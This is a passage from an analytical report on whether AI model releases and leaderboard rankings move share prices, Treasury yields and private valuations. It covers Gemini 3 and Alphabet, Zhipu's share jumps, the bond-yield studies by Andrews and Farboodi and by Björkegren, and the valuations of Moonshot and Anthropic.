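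The study can't show whether leaderboard rank affects share prices, because its calendar lists release dates but not ranks. Llama 4 counts the same as Gemini 3, even though Llama 4's second place on Arena belonged to an experimental version that Meta hadn't released. A follow-up could split the 29 releases by whether each model took first place. But returns varied so much between releases that the two groups' averages would have to differ by about two percentage points for the difference to be clear.

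### Gemini 3 in November 2025

After its release on 18 November 2025, Gemini 3 led Arena's tables for text, web development and vision, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. A week later, Lichtenberg reported that Alphabet's shares had risen 11% in five days and that Nvidia's had fallen nearly 4% since the launch. The model's top ranking may have moved these share prices, but the order of events makes that less certain.

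Much of Alphabet's rise came before the launch. Patnaik and Jaisinghani's *Alphabet AI chips, Gemini model position it to rival Nvidia* reported on 25 November that the shares had gained 37% since mid-October. They rose 11% in the last week of that period, so the gain over the month before was about 23%. The day before the launch, the shares hit a record after Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, disclosed that it had bought nearly 18 million of them, according to Fox Business' *Google shares hit record after Buffett's Berkshire surprise investment*.

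Investors also knew Gemini 3 was coming. The Nightly's *Google roars back* notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was promoting it on X by 15 November, and Hiner found that betting markets had favoured Gemini long before. Alphabet's share price on 17 November probably already reflected expectations of a strong model, so the release was news only to the extent that Gemini 3 beat those expectations.

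The largest rise came on Monday 24 November, when Alphabet gained 6.3%. The S&P 500 rose 1.5% that day, according to Newser's *Alphabet Leads Stock Market Rally* (2025). If Alphabet's β is 1.2 and its α is zero, the market accounts for 1.8 points of the gain, leaving an abnormal return of 4.5%. The abnormal return would be 3.6% if measured against the technology-heavy Nasdaq, which rose 2.7%, with a β of 1. Both estimates are large for a company of Alphabet's size.

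Columbia Gorge News attributed Alphabet's gain that Monday, the fourth trading day after Gemini 3's launch, to strong reviews of the model, and the wider rally to hopes of an interest-rate cut. Anthropic, in which Alphabet owns a stake, also released Claude Opus 4.5 that day. Gemini 3 had reached first place on Arena days earlier, and traders can act on a published rank within minutes, so the rank is unlikely to have caused the gain. Good reviews fit the timing better because they take longer to accumulate.

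The rise was also too large for a short lead to justify. Alphabet was worth about $3.9 trillion, so the abnormal part of Monday's gain was worth well over $100 billion. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) wrote that week that another state-of-the-art model would arrive "in a month or two", and two months in first place could hardly earn Google $100 billion. Investors had probably become more optimistic about Google's long-term prospects, such as its ability to keep pace with OpenAI and protect its search business. The rankings may have helped persuade them, along with the reviews and their own use of the model.

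### Were Google's chips the real news?

A report about Google's AI chips explains Nvidia's fall better than Gemini 3's rank does. The Information reported on Monday that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on the chips, known as TPUs. In late trading that evening, Alphabet rose by as much as 2.7% and Nvidia fell by as much as 2.7%, according to Turner's *Nvidia shares drop on report of Google challenge in AI chips*.

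Nvidia's shares seem to have lost little or nothing between the launch of Gemini 3 and the report about Meta. Lichtenberg's figure of a nearly 4% fall since the launch comes from midday on Tuesday, and Patnaik and Jaisinghani reported a 5.1% fall that day alone. The shares fell as much as 7% on Tuesday but recovered more than half of that by the end of the day, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia hit after report Meta may spend billions on Google AI chips*.

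The chip report can't explain Alphabet's best day, because the 6.3% gain came before the report was public. Bergen and Purnell (2025), in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’*, wrote that the report sent Alphabet's shares "soaring", but the shares rose by at most another 3.2% on Tuesday, when the report was public.

The effects of the model and the chips on share prices are also hard to separate, because Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs. *Nvidia is so spooked by Google’s sudden AI comeback* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes the fund manager Brian Kersmanc, who had argued a few days earlier that the press was underplaying this fact. Gemini 3's strength was evidence that TPUs work, and Meta's interest suggested that other companies would pay for them. The report of Meta's interest might have hurt Nvidia less if Gemini 3 had been mediocre.

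Shares of companies tied to OpenAI also fell, but some had been falling for weeks. Lichtenberg reported that Oracle had fallen more than 10% over five days and more than 30% over a month, so most of its loss came before Gemini 3 was released.

The result of an event study of this launch would depend largely on the event window. A two-day window, ending on 19 November, would miss Alphabet's best day. A window ending five trading days after the release, on 25 November, would include the interest-rate hopes, the chip report, Nvidia's quarterly results and the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

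### When a lab's own claims come before a jump

A model's effect on share price should be easier to see when the company does little besides develop models. A model worth $1 billion to Alphabet would have raised its market value by less than 0.03%. For Zhipu AI, the Chinese lab whose GLM models appear under the name Z.ai, $1 billion was about 9% of its market value in January 2026, soon after it listed in Hong Kong.

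Share prices have also jumped after earlier benchmark claims. In April 2024, shares of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, rose more than 30% in a morning after it said its SenseNova 5.0 model had matched or beaten GPT-4 Turbo on several benchmarks.

Zhipu's shares also rose in February 2026, after the company said that GLM-5 approached Claude Opus 4.5 on coding benchmarks and beat Gemini 3 Pro on some tests. CNBC could not verify these claims, but the shares closed 29% higher on 12 February, at HK$402, according to Lv (2026), in *Zhipu’s Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*.

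The rise had started earlier in the week. The shares peaked at HK$492 on the Friday, up about 120% in five days, according to China Daily's *Zhipu’s 120% surge in HK highlights China’s new AI market favorites* (2026). These figures imply that the shares began the week near HK$224 and had risen nearly 40%, to about HK$312, by Wednesday's close, before Thursday's jump.

Some investors may have expected the model's release. On 6 February OpenRouter began offering an anonymous model called Pony Alpha, which processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. According to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, users soon traced it to Zhipu, partly because its replies to certain prompts identified it as GLM.

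Hong Kong's index of technology shares hardly moved that week, so nearly all of Zhipu's gain was abnormal. But its rival MiniMax also gained about 40%. This looks more like enthusiasm for Chinese AI labs as a group than a belief that Zhipu was pulling ahead, since in that case MiniMax's shares should have fallen. However, MiniMax also had a new model of its own that week, M2.5. The following Monday, MiniMax rose another 25% and Zhipu only 4.7%, according to China Daily (2026), which noted that M2.5 had been compared directly with Claude Opus 4.6.

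Zhipu's next big release, GLM-5.2, came in June, and the company's shares rose 32.8% in a day. According to Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI's Stock Soaring* (2026), the release coincided with a US order to suspend the top American models overseas. Losing those competitors could have lifted Zhipu's shares even without a new model. The subscription price may also have mattered, since Chang reported in the South China Morning Post that it was a tenth of what Anthropic's premium plans cost.

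Zhipu's shares can also rise by about as much without a new model. Caixin (2026) reported a 31.4% rise on 12 January, which it linked to Chinese government support for AI in manufacturing.

| Date (2026) | Rise in Zhipu's shares | New model | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 31.4% | None | Government support for AI in manufacturing |
| 12 February | 29% | GLM-5 | Several rival Chinese releases |
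| 15 June | 32.8% | GLM-5.2 | US order suspending top American models overseas |

Later in June, Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion. Chang and Feng cited a note from JPMorgan, which had raised its forecasts of Zhipu's revenue by 7% to 16% after GLM-5.2. By then the shares had gained another 65% since the close on 15 June. The new model probably improved Zhipu's prospects, but the share price rose far more than JPMorgan's revenue forecasts.

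Cases like these are also a biased sample, because benchmark claims that don't move a share price rarely make the news. Releases can also lower listed labs' share prices. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell much further than those in Alphabet or Meta after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026).

### The search for a rank effect

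No published study appears to have separated the effect of a change in leaderboard rank on share prices from the effect of the model release itself. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses Arena scores in an event study of bonds rather than shares.

The closest study using share prices is Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026). It identified 392 occasions between February 2023 and March 2026 when a model set a new record on one of 46 benchmarks, and calculated abnormal returns from two days before each record to ten days after. Alphabet's abnormal returns averaged 2.4% around Google's 64 records. The study used Microsoft's shares for OpenAI, which was not publicly traded, and their abnormal returns averaged -1.3% around 169 records.

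The study's headline finding is that "Markets don't care", but every share-price result in its table is marked as statistically significant. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the study counts each record as a separate event even when one launch sets several on the same day. Microsoft's own four records have an infinite t-statistic, which is possible only if all four had exactly the same return, so they almost certainly came from a single launch. If Google's 64 records came from ten launches, the t-statistic for Alphabet would fall from about 3.5 to about 1.4.

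Even if the counting were fixed, the study would measure the combined effect of a model's launch and its benchmark record, as Synopticon Research acknowledges. Synopticon also notes that companies like Alphabet and Meta have little AI revenue relative to their market value, so a new record may hardly affect their share prices.

A better test would use rank changes well after a release, such as when Arena posts a new score or Artificial Analysis revises its index, and would need to measure returns over very short windows. Suppose an unexpected first place raises Alphabet's market value by 0.2%, or about $8 billion. If the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 1.5% a day, detecting that effect with daily prices would take about 225 events. Over half an hour, the typical variation is only about 0.4%, so fewer than 20 events would be enough, provided the researchers knew exactly when each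 new rank became public.

The test would be easier still with a company that earns most of its money from frontier models. Until now, stock market investors could bet on OpenAI or Anthropic only by buying shares in companies that own stakes in them, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. If Anthropic lists its shares, as Polymarket traders expect, researchers could compare its share price directly with its models' leaderboard rankings.

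## Bond yields and beliefs about AI's long-run effects

The price of a US Treasury bond can reveal something about what investors think AI will do to the whole economy. It reveals little about competition between AI companies, because the bond pays the same fixed amounts whichever lab is ahead. Economists have therefore used Treasury yields to study beliefs about AI's broader effects by looking at how yields move around model releases, and one of them checked whether the moves depend on a model's Arena score.

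### How AI could change interest rates

If people expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow against their future income. Interest rates then have to rise before enough of them will lend. People who fear that AI will kill everyone before a bond matures also have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either belief should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Uncertainty should lower them, because people tend to save more as a precaution when they can't tell how well off they will be.

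In a simple version of the theory, the real yield on a safe bond that repays in h years is about

r = ρ + γg + δ − ½γ²hσ².

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and σ is the uncertainty about that growth rate. δ is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless. Extinction would do that, but so would such abundance that nobody needs money, and it's impossible to tell from bond prices alone which one investors expect. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much.

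With that value of γ, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the yield by two percentage points, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by one percentage point. Increasing σ from zero to half a percentage point lowers the yield by about 5 basis points on a 10-year bond and 15 on a 30-year bond.

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that low real interest rates showed markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. But the level of interest rates also depends on government borrowing, central banks and much else. Researchers also dispute the link between growth and real rates, which some studies find to be weak or even negative. Changes in yields around AI news are easier to connect to AI than the level of yields is, provided that the effects of other news average out.

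### Yields around 30 release dates

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such changes. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

They used Arena to choose the four labs, each of which had a model in Arena's top ten in more than 60% of the leaderboard snapshots they collected, while Meta had one in 36%. They didn't use Arena's ranks after that, so a release counts the same whether its model came first or tenth, and the main results can't separate the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its release.

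Treasury yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, also fell. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no lasting pattern.

A 10-basis-point drop in yield adds about 1% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in ten years. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, a summary of the 2025 version, correctly reports that yields fell but then says "bond prices fell". A reader could conclude that investors were selling Treasuries after AI releases, when the evidence suggests they were willing to pay more for them.

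Measuring the effect is hard because the releases are close together. The researchers looked at windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release, and the average day in 2025 fell within nearly four of the longer windows. Their regression estimates a typical yield change for each day before and after a release, and adds these changes together when windows overlap. This method works well only if releases have similar effects.

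They ran two tests of whether chance could explain the declines. One compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years. The other keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for labs releasing models in clusters. The table gives the p-values, adjusted for testing many maturities at once. Researchers usually reject chance as the explanation when the p-value is below 0.05.

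| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 1.000 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 dates together, the evidence is moderate over the short window and weak over the long one.

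### Good and bad news about AI progress

The last two rows of the table use forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. More than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic skills and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. Andrews and Farboodi treated a release as good news about AI progress if the median forecast date moved earlier in the surrounding weeks, and as bad news if it moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the releases treated as good news.

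A result that is significant in one group but not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so the researchers also ranked all 30 releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields. For 10-year TIPS over the short window, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, so yields tended to fall most where forecasts moved earliest. Over the long window, the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily arise by chance.

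Even the short-window correlation is probably less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test counts releases with overlapping windows as separate observations. OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 within a week of each other in November 2025. The windows around those three releases contain mostly the same days, so together they provide little more evidence than a single release would.

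It is also odd that yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. One possible reason is that the "bad" releases weren't really bad. On another Metaculus question, the forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good releases and 0.5 points around the other 13. These increases come almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because the probability was above 95% from late 2023 and had little room to rise.

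### What changed from the 2025 version

The September 2025 version covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024 and included a fifth lab, DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi used the median change in yields over 15 trading days on each side of a release and did not adjust for overlapping windows. Among Treasuries, only the 30-year bond had a result that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The newer version has twice as many dates and stronger results for most maturities.

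The two versions also use the forecasts differently. In 2025, the researchers found that forecasts for a weaker form of general AI moved earlier around releases, while forecasts for full general AI showed no clear shift. The 2026 version uses the full general AI forecasts to divide the releases into two groups, 17 where the forecast moved in one direction and 13 where it moved in the other. This split is consistent with the 2025 finding, because moves in opposite directions could easily leave the typical forecast almost unchanged.

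Some release dates also changed. Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, probably because the labs announced these models some weeks before opening them to more users. The windows cover 15 trading days on each side of the release date, so the old and new windows don't overlap. Neither date is clearly wrong, but the researchers had to decide which day the news arrived, and in a sample of 30, a few of these decisions could affect the result.

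### Closed and open-weight models

The four labs' flagship models were all closed, meaning that the labs did not release the trained parameters. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University also studied open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others. His January 2026 paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, covers 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases up to August 2025.

Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open-weight one. Across all 47 releases, the change was close to zero. In a regression that accounts for overlapping windows, 30-year yields were down 17.6 basis points 15 trading days after a closed release and up 12.8 after an open-weight one. The difference between closed and open-weight releases is the most reliable finding. The rise around open-weight releases is less reliable,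 and in some tests that control for other economic news, it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

Including open-weight models also makes the overall effect more believable. Björkegren notes that the earlier estimates implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 together made long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. If open-weight releases raise yields, the combined effect could be small.

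### Does the Arena score matter?

Björkegren also grouped the releases by Arena score, comparing models above the median with those below it, and models closer to the best model of the time with those further behind. Neither comparison showed a consistent difference in how 30-year Treasury yields moved. This appears to be the most direct published test of whether a model's score affects asset prices.

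The test could easily have missed a real effect. The p-values in the main comparison imply that the average yield change for each group of about two dozen releases has a standard error of roughly 7 basis points. At the usual significance level, the test would detect a true gap of 10 basis points between high-scoring and low-scoring models less than one time in five. The gap would have to be about 27 basis points for the test to detect it four times in five.

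The scores also come from a snapshot taken on 4 August 2025, not from what investors saw at launch. Arena had not yet published a leaderboard when the first five of the 47 models were released. A model's score in the snapshot is a reasonable measure of how much users liked it, but the only score and rank that could have affected a launch-day reaction were those published at the time.

Licensing complicates the comparison further, because closed models tend to score higher. If a high score made yields fall more around closed releases and rise more around open-weight ones, the two effects would partly cancel in a comparison that included both kinds of release. Comparing high and low scorers among closed models alone would avoid this problem, but would leave only about 12 releases in each group.

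### Why the two papers disagree about forecasts

Björkegren divided releases by whether they moved the Metaculus forecast earlier or later, using the same question as Andrews and Farboodi, but found no meaningful difference between the two groups. The two papers differ in several ways that could explain their different results.

| | Andrews and Farboodi, July 2026 | Björkegren, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
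| Releases | 30 dates, all closed models | 24 closed and 23 open-weight models |
| Last release | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Main window | 15 and 30 trading days on each side | 15 trading days on each side |
| Bonds in the forecast comparison | Treasuries and TIPS of many maturities | 30-year Treasuries |
| Adjustment for overlapping windows | Regression | Regression |

The choice of bond may have contributed to the difference. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, the correlation between forecasts and Treasury yields over the short window was 0.43 for 30-year bonds and 0.59 for 20-year bonds. The regression method and the window are unlikely explanations, since Andrews and Farboodi adopted their method from Björkegren and got their clearest results from the same 15 days that he used.

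The most likely reason is the mix of closed and open-weight models. If good news from closed models lowers yields and good news from open-weight models raises them, combining the two would hide the effect. Björkegren looked at each type separately and found roughly this pattern. Closed-model releases that moved the forecast earlier came with larger declines in yields, while open-weight releases that did so came with very slightly larger rises. However, he calls these estimates "extremely imprecise".

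Andrews and Farboodi also tested a mixed sample that added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around releases that moved forecasts earlier, but the statistical evidence was weaker. This is consistent with open-weight models diluting the effect, but also with a weak effect that appears only in some samples. The forecast result is best treated as tentative evidence about closed models.

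### Are the release dates random?

Both papers assume that AI release dates don't coincide with other causes of falling yields. Labs probably don't plan launches around the bond market, but with so few dates, some could coincide by chance. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Investors often buy Treasuries in a banking crisis, which would have lowered yields even without the AI releases.

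Andrews and Farboodi checked that no single date produced their result. When they left out any one, two or three dates, yields still fell around the good-news releases, although leaving out some combinations of two or three made the decline statistically insignificant. The decline also remained at longer maturities after they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. Long-term yields fell more around good-news AI releases than around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions, or the publication of inflation, jobs or retail figures.

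The timing of the decline remains a problem. Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before the release. The researchers suggest that some investors had early information, and point out that METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But yields were already falling by then, and the news would have had to reach people who trade Treasuries, not just AI specialists. Before GPT-5 came out, a betting market on its release date began to move only four days ahead, though hints about the model's quality had circulated for months. Leaks may explain some of the early decline, but something unrelated to AI could also have been lowering yields.

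Björkegren's results make coincidence less likely, because other news would have had to push yields down around closed releases and up around open-weight ones, often only weeks apart. That could still happen by chance. The later releases from 2026 would be a useful check because neither paper used them.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

In the formula above, lower real yields mean that investors expect less growth, see a smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance, or have become more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of greater uncertainty, which should affect distant interest rates more than nearer ones. If lower growth expectations explain the whole decline and γ is 2, each release reduced expected yearly consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points. The total over 30 releases is 1.47 points, more than half of the usual US economic growth rate.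 The 2025 version implied a drop of 0.104 points per release, or almost the same total over its 15 releases.

The other extreme is to attribute the whole decline to a smaller chance of extinction or abundance. The yearly chance would then have fallen by 2.93 percentage points in total, so investors must have started out believing it was at least that high. A yearly chance of 2.93% compounds to about 59% over 30 years. It's hard to believe that the typical bond investor thought the chance was that high in 2022.

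Comparing ordinary Treasuries with TIPS also counts against this explanation. A change in the probability of extinction should affect the value of both in the same proportion, because both would be worthless after extinction. But long-term Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS around releases, which suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation. The evidence for this shift is only marginally significant.

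Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations would rise, if anything, and found the decline in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors may worry about AI displacing workers, but said the two had no specific evidence for this. Several economists have since proposed explanations in which AI raises growth and yields still fall.

One possibility is that AI makes the economy richer but leaves many people worse off. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, people who depend on wages may expect to have less to spend, so they save more and bid up safe bonds, which lowers yields. In Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Low rates are therefore compatible with very fast growth under his assumptions,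 but the model doesn't show that investors expect such a future.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that wealthy households save a larger share of any extra money, so if AI makes them wealthier, more money goes into bonds and yields fall. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* makes a related argument, that AI could increase demand for safe assets in the medium term even if it raises growth later. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in persuading people that bonds will do well.

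Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had clearly risen around the same releases. But a broad index moves so much from day to day that a small gain would be hard to detect.

Another possibility is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, and investors might accept lower yields because they would worry less about the government's debts. According to Blockworks, Lustig cites US Congressional Budget Office data in which spending rises by only eight cents for each extra dollar of revenue from growth. Lustig estimates that if AI added half a percentage point to productivity growth, revenue would reach 20.1% of GDP by 2055 and spending would fall to 18.9%.

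If an improvement in the government's finances were the main cause of the fall in Treasury yields, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. Corporate bond yields also fell by about as much as Treasury yields, whereas an improvement in the government's finances alone should have lowered Treasury yields by more. But AI news could also have made companies look safer, so this evidence weakens the explanation without ruling it out.

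Some of these explanations account for the difference between closed and open-weight models better than others. A strong closed model could concentrate profits in a few companies, while a strong open-weight one could spread the gains more widely, which fits the explanations based on inequality. It is less obvious why an open-weight release would make the US government a riskier borrower. Björkegren suggests that open-weight models may also lead more companies to invest in their own AI systems, which could raise interest rates by increasing demand for funds. Data on company borrowing after each type of release could test this, but neither paper includes any.

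## Funding rounds, valuations and capital spending

Publicly traded shares and bonds change price every trading day, but a private AI lab gets a new price only when it sells shares to investors, perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody can therefore measure how its value moved in the hours after a leaderboard changed. Evidence that leaderboard rank affects a lab's valuation has to come from what investors said and from what else had happened at the lab since its last funding round.

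### From the pitch to the price

A lab that wants money usually starts with a presentation, and a high leaderboard rank is easy to include. Interested investors then check the claims by trying the model, talking to customers and reading the accounts. If they go ahead, they and the lab agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the lab is worth without the new investment. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation, which is the figure in most headlines.

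A leaderboard rank probably matters most early on, when it can get a little-known lab a meeting with investors. Once investors have seen the lab's sales, its rank adds little to what they know about current demand, though it may still affect their forecasts.

PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, used both a benchmark and commercial results to assess Anthropic. It gave Anthropic a score of 9.0 for "moat durability", meaning the company's ability to hold off competitors. It first cited a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.8 got 69.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 58.6%. It then wrote that "the moat is not the benchmark" and pointed to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the market for coding in large companies. An investor who accepted those commercial figures would have had good reason to give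 a high score without the benchmark.

### Moonshot's rising valuation

Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, is the best-documented case of a lab raising money soon after strong benchmark results. The table combines press reports of its funding rounds with Sacra's estimates of its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year).

| Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Annualised revenue | Recent model |
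|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | – | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | about $20 billion | $200 million (April) | Kimi K2.6 |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | $300 million (June) | Kimi K3 |
| October 2026 | – | about $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | Kimi K3 series |

Before the first of these rounds, K2 Thinking drew attention for reported scores above GPT-5's, according to Digital Today. Yet the $4.3 billion valuation was only modestly above the $3 billion that The Next Web (2026) gives for December 2024. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* reported that Moonshot planned to spend the money on computing capacity and on developing K3. Investors were therefore partly paying for a model that leaderboards could not yet rank. Value the Markets' *Moonshot AI Achieves $4.8 Billion Valuation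 Amid Growing Investor Interest* credited the next small rise in valuation to the successful Hong Kong listings of Moonshot's rivals Zhipu and MiniMax.

The big jump came in May. Data Phoenix mentioned that Kimi K2.5 had nearly topped coding benchmarks earlier in the year. Entrepreneur Loop's *Moonshot AI Funding Reaches $20B as China’s Open-Weight AI Bet Pays Off* instead credited annual recurring revenue, which had passed $100 million in March and doubled by April. Both explanations could be right, since a strong model attracts customers whether or not they have seen its rank.

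In *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion*, Lv (2026) attributed investors' enthusiasm for the July round largely to Silicon Valley's interest in K3, an explanation that concerns the model's reception and doesn't mention a leaderboard rank. KrASIA reported that Moonshot had entered the round at a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion and had first sought $1 billion to $2 billion. If so, part of the enthusiasm increased the amount raised. Raising $3.5 billion instead of $1 billion adds $2.5 billion to the post-money valuation even at the same price per share. One of the reported lead investors, China's National AI Industry Investment Fund, may have aims besides profit.

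From May to October, Moonshot's valuation grew to about two and a half times its May level, while its annualised revenue rose fivefold. Investors valued the company at about 100 times annualised revenue in May and, by Sacra's figures, about 50 times in October. They could have reached these valuations without paying extra for a leaderboard rank. Moonshot's rank could still have contributed indirectly by attracting customers, but the company was not first overall, and K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader in the October version of the Intelligence Index.

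Anthropic's valuation also rose while its models ranked highly. Its Claude models won every monthly Polymarket contract from February to September 2026. Around the end of May, Anthropic passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI startup, at nearly $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. But its second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of its share-sale documents. That growth would have led investors to raise their valuations even without Arena's rankings.

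### Labs with nothing to rank

Some labs have raised money at high valuations without having a model to test. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, reportedly reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 before releasing any product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in July 2025, before releasing a model.

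At the end of 2025, investors valued Moonshot at about a seventh of Safe Superintelligence's earlier reported valuation, even though people were comparing Moonshot's model with GPT-5. Political risk and the difficulty of investing in China explain some of that difference. Still, a famous founder can evidently persuade investors without a leaderboard rank, which may matter more to a lab whose founders they don't know.

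Fudan University published an argument that a successful SpaceX listing would lead investors to value OpenAI and Anthropic less by model performance and more by practical measures. Anthropic gave investors many such measures in its share sale.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company has to file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, describing its business and risks. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion.

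According to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, one of the filing's few concrete figures about Anthropic's products was that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. This figure doesn't show how the model compares with those of OpenAI or Google, but it is closer to what business customers care about. In a survey of 820 decision-makers reported in Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, 55% judged AI by productivity and 51% by cost reduction.

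A rank would also have gone out of date quickly, because the lead on the Intelligence Index changed twice in the three weeks before the 17 November amendment.

The risks Anthropic listed include false answers that sound confident, changes to usage limits, and the retirement of models that customers had built their work around. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlighted a warning that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The revenue figures are more useful than either set of warnings to an investor judging whether Anthropic can keep its customers.

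*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that customers paying by usage brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Usage-based payment exposes Anthropic to falling token prices and lets those customers cut their spending as soon as a rival offers something better. So far, most have increased their spending. Huxiu gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

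Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. This could be because customers choose the best model available from any lab, or because they move to each new Claude model without looking at rivals. To know which, an investor would need to see how many customers left for another lab after Anthropic lost a lead.

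Anthropic's first filing left out its third-quarter results. The critic Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, warned buyers about the omission, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic hadn't had time to prepare the results to the required standard. Anthropic added them a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that they showed revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

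Companies can also give investors a ranking by sales. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, Zhipu cited a consultancy's ranking of Chinese AI developers by 2024 revenue, which placed Zhipu first among independent firms. Such a ranking is also out of date, but it at least measures what customers paid.

### Models that no leaderboard ranks

When Anthropic first filed for its listing in June, it had a model called Mythos that only selected partners could use. Leaderboards can rank only the models they have access to, so the order of labs in a public table depends partly on what each lab has chosen to release. For example, a lab that sells its best model, which scores 65, will rank above a lab that sells a model scoring 62 and has another in-house that would score 70.

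The labs may not know how large the gap is either. According to a summary carried by Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its staff used its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and that Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to its products. Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. Even an investor who could see every internal score would still have had trouble measuring the newest models.

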